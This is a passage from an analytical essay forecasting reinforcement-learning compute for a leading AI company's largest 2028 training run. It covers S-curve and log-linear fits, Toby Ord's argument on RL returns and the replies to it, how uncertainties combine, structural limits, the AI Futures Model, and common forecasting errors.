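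The multiplier is also hard to measure near the old recipe's asymptote. If that asymptote were really 0.62 instead of 0.60, an error within the study's noise, the multiplier at a score of 0.58 would be 3 instead of 6. If it were 0.58, the old recipe would never reach that score, and there would be no multiplier. At a score of 0.5, the same errors only move the multiplier between 1.7 and 2.5. It is therefore safer to compare recipes at a score well below the lower asymptote, and to report that score with the multiplier. The multiplier is the same at every score only if both recipes have the same starting score, asymptote and steepness. It is then the ratio of their Cmid values.

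A better recipe can have a multiplier below 1, as with the longer attempts in Khatri and colleagues' study. Assuming a starting score of 0.2, the standard version needed about 6,400 chip-hours to reach 0.55 and the version with longer attempts needed about 22,000, so its multiplier at that score is 0.3. The version with longer attempts scores higher only after about 40,000 chip-hours, and only it can reach scores above 0.61.

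Few published results compare how much compute different methods need to reach the same score. *sGPO* (2026) describes a method that first runs the model on the training problems to profile them, then uses the results to make training more efficient. The method used 1.9 exaFLOP (1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP) in total, compared with 5.2 for DAPO, and reached slightly better accuracy, which gives a multiplier of 2.7. DAPO dates from March 2025 and the new method from June 2026. If each was typical of good practice at the time, RL methods improved about 2.2-fold a year, which is within the range of 1.5 to 10 suggested earlier. This is only one comparison at a tiny scale, so it should change the estimate very little.

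Other gains that look like RL multipliers belong elsewhere in the formula. Khatri and colleagues' larger model beat the smaller one's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Most of that saving comes from the larger model's size and better pretraining rather than from a better RL method. Savings from keeping chips busy count towards utilisation, as explained above.

### When the curve looks straight

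The middle of an S-curve is almost a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so some researchers fit a simpler, log-linear equation:

**score = R₀ + k × log(C/Cref)**

Here each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, set by k. Cref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. Shen and colleagues used this form for their chess models because their runs were too short to show where the curve would level off.

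In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both equations. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute.

Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run with only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both equations predicted mathematics scores accurately at up to twice the fitted compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable. These were also harder tests than those in Khatri and colleagues' study, because the benchmarks came from outside the training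 problems.

In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical explanation for why both curves fit. They model RL as a shift in how often a model picks each of the strategies it already has. They prove that both equations closely approximate this process over a short enough stretch of training, with an error that can grow as the square of the stretch's length. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of which equation will hold later.

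The estimated asymptote can depend on the unit used to measure compute. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the model trained on both kinds of problems had reached about 37% by step 200. Cheng and colleagues fitted an asymptote of 48.5% when they measured compute in chip-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The same run therefore appeared to have either more than ten points left to gain or about one.

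A safe range of about twofold is very short for a forecaster. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months.

Extra compute can also improve a model at one kind of task while making it worse at another. The mathematics run raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME problems from 14% to 33%, but its score on a test of using software tools fell from 31% to 23%. AIME is the American school competition on which OpenAI had tested o1.

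### Tasks, attempts and updates

The curves above describe fixed recipes, but a company can also divide the same compute in different ways:

**attempts in a run = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates**

*IsoCompute Playbook* reports experiments on this split with three small language models and about 120,000 chip-hours. On easy problems, which the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem rose to 512 as the budget grew, and 2,048 attempts did no better. On hard problems, which the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off sooner, and 512 attempts gave a lower final score. Many of the extra attempts went to hard problems the model never solved, and it learned nothing from them.

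On easy problems, extra attempts mainly made the model more consistent, so it succeeded on all four of four tries more often. On hard problems, they helped it find rare solutions, so it succeeded on at least one of four tries more often.

Theory suggests that when a model trains on only one problem, compute is better used for more updates than for more attempts per update. But with many problems, an update that helps with one can hurt another. More attempts at each problem made progress more even and left fewer problems unsolved.

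Khatri and colleagues found little difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they tried only a narrow range and kept the total batch size fixed, so the two results are compatible.

If larger budgets should go partly to more attempts per problem, which can run in parallel, a company with ten times the compute doesn't need a training run ten times as long. But this works only while the company has enough problems. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts per problem stopped rising at 256, and 512 made the model overfit and do worse on problems it hadn't trained on.

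*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to divide a training budget for models that carry out tasks by using tools. Adding environments improved results fastest, followed by adding tasks and then attempts. Dividing the budget accordingly made training up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of mostly adding attempts. A forecaster who follows Redwood Research's convention would not count all of that gain as algorithmic progress, because a company has to pay for the extra environments.

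### Ord's argument

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives the most pessimistic estimate of how much extra RL compute improves a model. It compares two ways to raise a model's score, training it with more RL and letting it use more compute to reason for longer when it answers. Ord concludes that a gain that takes 100 times more compute when answering takes about 10,000 times more compute in RL training.

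The main evidence is a pair of charts of AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1, each covering a roughly hundredfold range of compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. Because the RL trend is about half as steep, the gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more RL compute.

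A later OpenAI chart extends the RL line to o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15 to 16 points per tenfold increase. Ord also found that o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens. That would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, though OpenAI has not disclosed one.

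Ord then extrapolates to a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that the same gain takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. By the rule above, that corresponds to 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Companies could afford early increases because RL started as a small share of training cost. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pretraining, increasing it tenfold raised the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two costs are equal, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Writing in November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL before cheap scaling ended.

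### The replies

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but considers the evidence for the 10,000 figure thin because it consists of a few points read off OpenAI's charts, with no absolute amounts of compute. Epoch AI's complaint that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes is weaker than it seems, because Ord also found a version of the chart with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range.

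A better objection is that the slope depends on the method. Epoch AI notes that in Khatri and colleagues' study, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as the curve for the method DeepSeek used for R1. Because the slope is in the exponent, doubling it would reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to 100, making RL compute as productive as inference compute.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide an independent check on Ord's slope. Their straight-line fits for the 2024 AIME problems imply a gain of about 13 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute in the run with only mathematics, and 22 points in the run that added coding problems. OpenAI's 15 to 16 points lie between them, so Ord's slope seems realistic for this kind of test. But extrapolating these lines to a gain of 60 points gives about 40,000 times more compute for the first run and 550 times for the second, so adding 5,000 problems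 changed the extrapolated compute requirement by a factor of about 70. Neither model would gain 60 points in practice, since the fitted asymptotes are below 50%. On LiveCodeBench, the slopes were only 3 and 4.5 points per tenfold increase.

The comparisons between released models are also confounded. o3 may have had better training problems and a better RL method than o1, as well as more compute, in which case compute alone contributed less than Ord assumes. GPT-5's RL compute is unknown, so its lower token use can't confirm the rule. Ord's claim that longer reasoning provided most of the first gain rests partly on a comparison of Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and assumes that Anthropic built one from the other. Ord describes this only as likely, and Anthropic may have changed more than the amount of RL.

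Extra compute at inference cannot always replace RL. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 tries at each problem before and after training them with RL on mathematics. On a set of planning puzzles, the share that the Qwen model solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, so RL made new solutions reachable in practice. On the 2024 AIME problems, the share fell from 90% to 83%, a difference of only two problems. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves the model already favoured, but on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent.

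Ord also worries that companies must pay for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of the decline in cost may come from small models that do better on benchmarks than in real work. Falling costs make longer reasoning affordable sooner, but they don't change how much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to a score.

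### How much of the argument survives

Ord is right that returns to RL compute diminish, which both the straight-line fits and the S-curves support. He is also right that the cheap increases in RL compute are over, because RL's share of training can't grow another thirtyfold. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 fairly describes OpenAI's early reasoning models on one mathematics competition, but forecasters can't assume it holds for later methods or other tasks.

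The figure of 1,000,000 deserves much less weight. It combines the uncertain RL slope with a rough exchange rate between pretraining and inference compute, and extends both far beyond the data. OpenAI's best models have improved greatly since o3, but their pretraining has improved too, so this progress doesn't settle whether the figure is right.

Even at Ord's rate, more RL can be a good investment. OpenAI spent around $8 billion on compute to serve customers in 2025. If a tenfold increase in RL let its models reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, OpenAI could save up to $5 billion a year. Expanding a $200 million RL stage tenfold would add a one-time cost of $1.8 billion. A second tenfold increase would cost another $18 billion and save less than $2 billion a year, so at that level of use it would not pay for itself quickly.

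For competition mathematics, a reasonable working range in the middle of the curve is 13 to 22 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. A threefold error in RL compute changes the predicted score by about 6 to 10 points, and by less once the model is close to its asymptote.

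## Combining the estimates and ranking the uncertainties

A full forecast needs values for all six factors in the same year and a way to combine their errors. The example is the largest final run that a leading company completes in 2028, with 2026 as the base year for effective compute. OpenAI is the most convenient company because it has disclosed more about its total compute than its rivals.

### Six values for 2028

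OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company presentation from July put spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. To reach that total, annual spending would have to grow about 1.65-fold a year, to roughly $135 billion in 2028. OpenAI's planned power capacity implies a similar figure. The company paid $16 billion in 2025 for an average of about 1.25 gigawatts, so the 12 gigawatts it may have by the end of 2027 would cost about $150 billion a year.

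Company plans are unreliable, though. In February OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion, and the July figure is 43% higher, although Stan notes that the two may not cover the same categories. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the company's cash burn for 2026 about 80% above an earlier figure. A median of $150 billion with a factor of two either way seems about right.

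The largest run of 2026 took perhaps 2.5% of spending. For 2028, 2% seems more likely, because customers are using more of the chips. This assumes research gets 40% of compute, final runs get a tenth of that, and the largest model gets half of what final runs use. The last two shares could each be wrong by a factor of two, and the research share by a factor of 1.4, which together give a range of 0.7% to 5.7%. A range this wide seems justified, because Sam McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models showed that a careful outside estimate had been about four times too high.

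A third is still a reasonable median for the RL share. A limit on pretraining loss would push the share up, while OpenAI's recent burst of progress in pretraining gives companies a reason to put more compute into pretraining.

Peak FLOP per dollar would grow from 2 × 10¹⁸ to 4.4 × 10¹⁸ in two years at the long-run rate of 49% a year. The table rounds this down to 4 × 10¹⁸ because Nvidia's Rubin chips improve much less in BF16 than in shorter number formats. Changes in GPU rents could raise or lower this estimate. Rents rose for most of 2026, but The Information has since reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

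Utilisation, as a fraction of BF16 peak, was probably about 25% for a whole run in 2026. Epoch AI found that it has risen about 1.1-fold a year, which would bring it to 30%, but only 22 models had usable figures, and longer attempts could easily cancel that gain. The low end depends on utilisation during RL, which Denain and Wu give as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The midpoints of these ranges, on a log scale, are 10% and 3%. If 3% is right, the average for the whole run is only about 8%. The high end is 60%, because Rubin runs FP8 more than four times as fast as BF16.

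The algorithmic multiplier is the hardest to estimate. A threefold gain a year, the starting point suggested earlier for RL, gives 9 after two years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that software was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, and describes its inputs as "basically educated guesses". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That guess covers post-training, but it also counts gains from better data, such as RL environments, so not all of the tenfold belongs in the multiplier. The range of 1.5-fold to tenfold a year compounds to between 2.25 and 100 over two years. Its midpoint on a log scale is 15, or 3.9-fold a year.

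| Factor | 2026 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compute spending | $50 billion | $150 billion | $75–300 billion | Company plans, with the range a judgement |
| Fraction for one final run | 2.5% | 2% | 0.7–5.7% | Evidence on final runs as a group, judgement on the largest one |
| RL share | One third | One third | 14–82% | Judgement |
| Peak BF16 FLOP per dollar | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2–8 × 10¹⁸ | Market prices and a measured trend |
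| Utilisation | 25% | 25% | 10–60% | Evidence for pretraining, mostly judgement for RL |
| Algorithmic multiplier | 1 | 15 | 2.25–100 | Judgement |

### The arithmetic

In 2028, 2% of $150 billion leaves $3 billion for the run. At peak speed that buys 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and at 25% utilisation it buys 3 × 10²⁷. RL gets a third:

**physical RL compute = $150 billion × 0.02 × ⅓ × 4 × 10¹⁸ × 0.25 = 10²⁷ FLOP**

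Multiplying by 15 gives 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute. The same calculation for 2026, the base year, gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for both physical and effective compute. Physical RL compute therefore grows 4.8-fold in two years, and effective RL compute grows 72-fold.

A 4.8-fold increase is slow by past standards. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would mean 25-fold over two years. *Slowdown After 2028* instead tracks the raw speed of the largest training systems and finds growth of 3.55-fold a year, or nearly 13-fold over two. The forecast here is lower mainly because spending grows more slowly. The cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the budget in this example grows only from $1.25 billion to $3 billion. If the old trend continued, RL would get about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028, which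 is inside the 90% range but near the top.

Estimating the number of attempts also requires the model's size and the length of each attempt. The run leaves 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. At 60 to 120 training tokens per active parameter, that is enough for a model with 1.7 to 2.4 trillion active parameters, so 2 trillion is a fair median. That would be a big model, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, although the leading companies no longer report theirs. Attempt length is close to a pure guess. At 100,000 tokens, each attempt takes 8 × 2 × 10¹² × 10⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for 625 million attempts.

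The number of attempts may be lower than in 2026. If pretraining compute grows 4.8-fold, the best model size grows about 2.2-fold. If attempts also become three times longer, each one takes 6.6 times as much compute, and the number of attempts falls by about a quarter from roughly 860 million.

### How the errors combine

Multiplying the low ends of the six estimates gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and multiplying the high ends gives 7 × 10³⁰. That range is far too wide, because all six estimates would have to be far off in the same direction to reach either end.

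A better method works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the factors are independent, their variances add. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so a 90% range spans 3.29 of them:

**standard deviation = log₁₀(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

Four invented factors have high-to-low ratios of 4 for the budget, 10 for the RL share, 4 for hardware and 30 for algorithms. Their standard deviations in log10 units are 0.18, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.45, and the squares of these, 0.033, 0.092, 0.033 and 0.202, sum to 0.361. The budget therefore contributes 9% of the variance, the RL share 26%, hardware 9% and algorithms 56%. The combined standard deviation is the square root of 0.361, or 0.60. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.99, so the 90% range extends about tenfold in either direction.

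The ranges tabulated for 2028 give this ranking:

| Factor | High ÷ low | Standard deviation | Share of variance, physical compute | Share of variance, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic multiplier | 44 | 0.50 | Not included | 50% |
| Fraction for one final run | 8 | 0.27 | 30% | 15% |
| RL share | 6 | 0.24 | 22% | 11% |
| Utilisation | 6 | 0.24 | 22% | 11% |
| Yearly compute spending | 4 | 0.18 | 13% | 7% |
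| Peak FLOP per dollar | 4 | 0.18 | 13% | 7% |

The variances add up to 0.25 for physical compute and 0.51 for effective compute. This gives a range of about a factor of 7 either way for physical compute and about a factor of 15 either way for effective compute.

| Result | 2026 | 2028 median | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical RL compute | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 7 × 10²⁷ |
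| Effective RL compute | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Attempts | 860 million | 625 million | 27 million to 15 billion |

The range for attempts allows a factor of two either way for model size and for the FLOP per parameter per token, and a factor of ten for attempt length. Attempt length accounts for more than half of the variance. The algorithmic multiplier does not affect this range, because the chips have to perform every operation of an attempt however good the method is.

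Uncertainty about spending adds little to the uncertainty in effective compute, although spending gets most of the press coverage. Knowing OpenAI's 2028 compute bill exactly would narrow the forecast range only from a factor of 15 to a factor of 13 or 14, whereas knowing the algorithmic multiplier would narrow it to a factor of 7.

Growth since 2026 is easier to forecast than the level in 2028, because some errors are the same in both years and cancel. If the true utilisation is 12% instead of 25% in both 2026 and 2028, both estimated levels are too high but the estimated growth is right. Suppose growth is uncertain by a factor of two either way for each of spending, the run's fraction and the RL share, and by about 1.6 for the two hardware factors. With the uncertainty in algorithms included, the 72-fold growth in effective compute then has a range of about 7-fold to 750-fold, a factor of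 ten either way. Algorithms contribute two thirds of that variance.

### When the factors move together

The calculation so far treats the factors as independent, but a company with more money also runs more experiments, which help it find better algorithms. When two factors are correlated, the total variance gains an extra term equal to 2 × the correlation × the product of the two standard deviations. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between spending and the algorithmic multiplier, this term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.09, and the range for effective compute widens from a factor of 15 to a factor of 19. Cheaper chips also allow more experiments, and assuming the same correlation there widens the range to a factor of 23.

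Other correlations narrow the range, such as the one between RL's share of compute and average utilisation. If utilisation is 15% in RL and 40% in pretraining, raising RL's share from 14% to 82% cuts average utilisation from 32% to 17%. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.4, which brings the factor back down to 21.

A causal model may be more useful than a correlation coefficient, which only describes the link between compute and algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats algorithmic progress as the result of experiment compute. If compute and time horizons (the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time) have both grown at constant rates, the paper's model implies that a slowdown in compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons in proportion.

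In this forecast, spending triples and a dollar buys twice as many operations, so experiment compute grows sixfold by 2028. If it grew only 2.4-fold, which is half as much on a log scale, physical RL compute would be 2.4 times lower. Under the paper's assumption, the algorithmic multiplier would also fall, from 15 to its square root, 3.9, making effective compute more than nine times lower. A forecaster who treated the factors as independent would expect effective compute to be only 2.4 times lower. The paper calls its assumption contestable, and the assumption excludes one important case, in which AI systems speed up research so much that progress accelerates without more compute.

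A pocket calculator is enough if the forecast is a plain product and the ranges are roughly symmetric on a log scale. It is not enough when a factor has a hard limit, when one factor depends on another in a complicated way, or when an event may or may not happen. The RL share, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but a log-normal curve with a median of a third and this range puts about 2% of its probability above that limit. In such cases forecasters usually use a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with random inputs, as Denain and Wu did for the cost of final runs. The simulation can apply any rules the forecaster writes, and correlations are easy to include.

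### Changing the structure

All of this assumes that the formula is right. If it is wrong, the resulting error in the forecast could be larger than the error caused by its inputs.

**Too few tasks.** Suppose a model can usefully train on each problem ten times, making 128 attempts each time. To use 625 million attempts, the company needs about 490,000 good problems. If it has only 100,000, it runs out of them after 128 million attempts, which use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is no more compute than in 2026, despite three times the spending. Longer attempts would raise this limit, because each problem would use more compute.

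**Too little time.** Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses one year of continuous running as a soft upper limit on any training run. A company can still get more compute within that year by adding chips. In RL this works only up to a point, because extra chips don't make any single attempt finish sooner. The limit is

**maximum RL compute = FLOP per token × tokens per second × seconds × attempts under way at once**

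At 60 tokens per second, one stream of attempts produces 467 million tokens in 90 days. If the company updates the model on batches of 2,048 attempts and tolerates attempts up to eight updates old, it can run about 16,000 at once. With 2 trillion active parameters, the run can use at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This maximum doesn't depend on attempt length, because longer attempts mean fewer of them. The company could reach 10²⁷ FLOP with batches of about 17,000 attempts. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raised asymptotic performance, but the largest batch they reported was 2,048, and nobody has published evidence that batches eight times larger still help.

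When either limit applies, RL compute is the smaller of what the company can pay for and what it can use. Extra spending then makes no difference, and the ranking of the uncertainties changes completely.

A 90-day stop to all training and research would lower physical RL compute in 2028 by about 18% and effective RL compute by about 40%. The losses would probably be smaller, because companies would keep installing chips. If all training and research instead halted completely from the end of 2026, the largest run available in 2028 would still be the one from 2026. Assuming a 10% probability of such a halt, a figure invented for illustration, the median for effective compute falls by only about 20%, but the low end of the 90% range falls by a factor of five, to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

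**The multiplier may grow with scale.** By Epoch AI's figures for Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. The gains from two years of refinements to RL probably depend less on scale than the gains from a change of network design. If the multiplier doubles with each tenfold increase and equals 15 at the median budget, a run that gets only 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a multiplier of about 8. The median estimate of effective compute stays the same, but any error factor in physical compute is raised to the power 1.3, which widens the range from a factor of 15 to a factor of 23.

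| Change | Physical RL compute | Effective RL compute | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 625 million |
| 100,000 usable problems | 2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 128 million |
| 90 days with batches of 2,048 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 76 million |
| Complete halt from the end of 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 860 million |
| Multiplier doubles with each tenfold budget | 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸, with a wider range | 625 million |

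Effective compute changes the most, by a factor of 72 under a complete halt, because a halt removes the algorithmic gains as well as the growth in hardware. But such a halt is unlikely, and the limits from tasks and time seem much more plausible. Both limits would lower the forecast, which is a reason to put the true median somewhat below the calculated one, though nobody knows enough about companies' stocks of tasks to say by how much.

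### How the AI Futures Model does it

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the AI Futures Model, the best-known recent forecast built on effective compute. The model forecasts when AI will be able to take over all of a leading company's coding, a milestone called Automated Coder, and what happens after that. The original version estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons on coding tasks. Unlike Cotra's report, the model doesn't derive this requirement from the human brain.

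In the model, algorithmic progress comes from research, which depends on human and AI labour, experiment compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. Growth in experiment compute therefore affects algorithmic progress directly, with no need to guess a correlation between them. The model's parameters are also drawn at random, and its designers specified correlations between some of them, such as how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research taste.

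The model does not separate RL from pretraining. It uses one quantity for training compute and one for software efficiency, and the benchmark trend relates their product to capability. When a company moves compute from pretraining to RL and its models improve, the gain appears as higher software efficiency. This is reasonable in a model of overall capability, but a forecaster can't derive an RL share or an RL multiplier from it. The model also assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so it doesn't account for a shortage of RL tasks. Eli, one of its authors, lengthens his own forecast partly for that reason.

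The authors account for RL through their own judgement instead. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that progress had probably sped up since 2024 because RL was scaling rapidly, and expected it to return to the long-run rate as RL became the majority of training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes the same argument. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Broader measures show little sign of a slowdown so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI still described its capability index as rising in a straight line, at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Faster progress in pretraining may have made up for slower growth in RL.

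In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) replaced effective compute with Epoch AI's capability index as the measure shown by default. It explains that defining effective compute requires some measure of capability, to tell when two models are equally capable. It adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The underlying model has changed little, since it treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. But the objection is a good one, especially for RL, where the multiplier depends so much on the tasks chosen.

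The same update added an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, because a new algorithm improves a released model only after someone trains a model with it. This made the later stages of the forecast somewhat slower. The compute inputs had not changed since December 2025, and Brendan, another author, had come to expect more investment than those inputs reflect. The forecasts also hold only if development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out pauses.

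The model's history shows how much forecasts can depend on model structure. The December 2025 version forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the authors' previous model, and they attribute more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence. About two years of a five-year shift came from assuming a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone, and about one year from adding experiment compute to the model. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

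### Common errors and their signs

Some mistakes have a predictable direction. The sizes in the table refer to the 2028 forecast.

| Error | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Treating all of a company's compute as one run's | Too high | 50-fold |
| Treating all of its research compute as one run's | Too high | 20-fold |
| Repeating the RL share's rise from 1% to a third | Too high | 33-fold |
| Using the 13-fold yearly fall in prices as the algorithmic multiplier | Too high | 11-fold |
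| Counting hardware progress again inside the multiplier | Too high | 2.2-fold |
| Multiplying Rubin's FP8 peak by utilisation measured against BF16 | Too high | 4.4-fold |
| Multiplying Rubin's BF16 peak by utilisation measured against FP8 | Too low | 4.4-fold |
| Raising the RL share to 60% without lowering utilisation | Too high | 1.25-fold |
| Dividing effective compute by the 2028 model's FLOP per attempt | Too many attempts | 15-fold |
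| Assuming 30% algorithmic progress a year, as Cotra did | Too low | 9-fold |
| Treating related factors as independent | Range too narrow | A factor of 15 instead of 21 |

Forecasters can easily mistake a company's total compute for its training compute, because companies announce data centres rather than training runs. Even AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which describes a leading company growing extremely fast, allocates at most 20% of that company's compute to training runs in 2027, with 35% going to experiments and 20% to synthetic data.

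Extrapolating growth from a catch-up phase is a harder mistake to notice, because each step looks like ordinary trend-following. Josh You avoided it in May 2025 by asking when RL compute would reach total training compute. The same check works for any component that grows faster than the whole. In this forecast, if RL's share rose another 33-fold, it would reach 1,100% of the training run's compute.

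Most of the errors in the table inflate the forecast, and their effects multiply when combined. Someone who assumed that one run used all of OpenAI's compute, and who used falling prices as the algorithmic multiplier, would overshoot by a factor of more than 500. Avoiding those two mistakes matters more than any adjustment to the six ranges.
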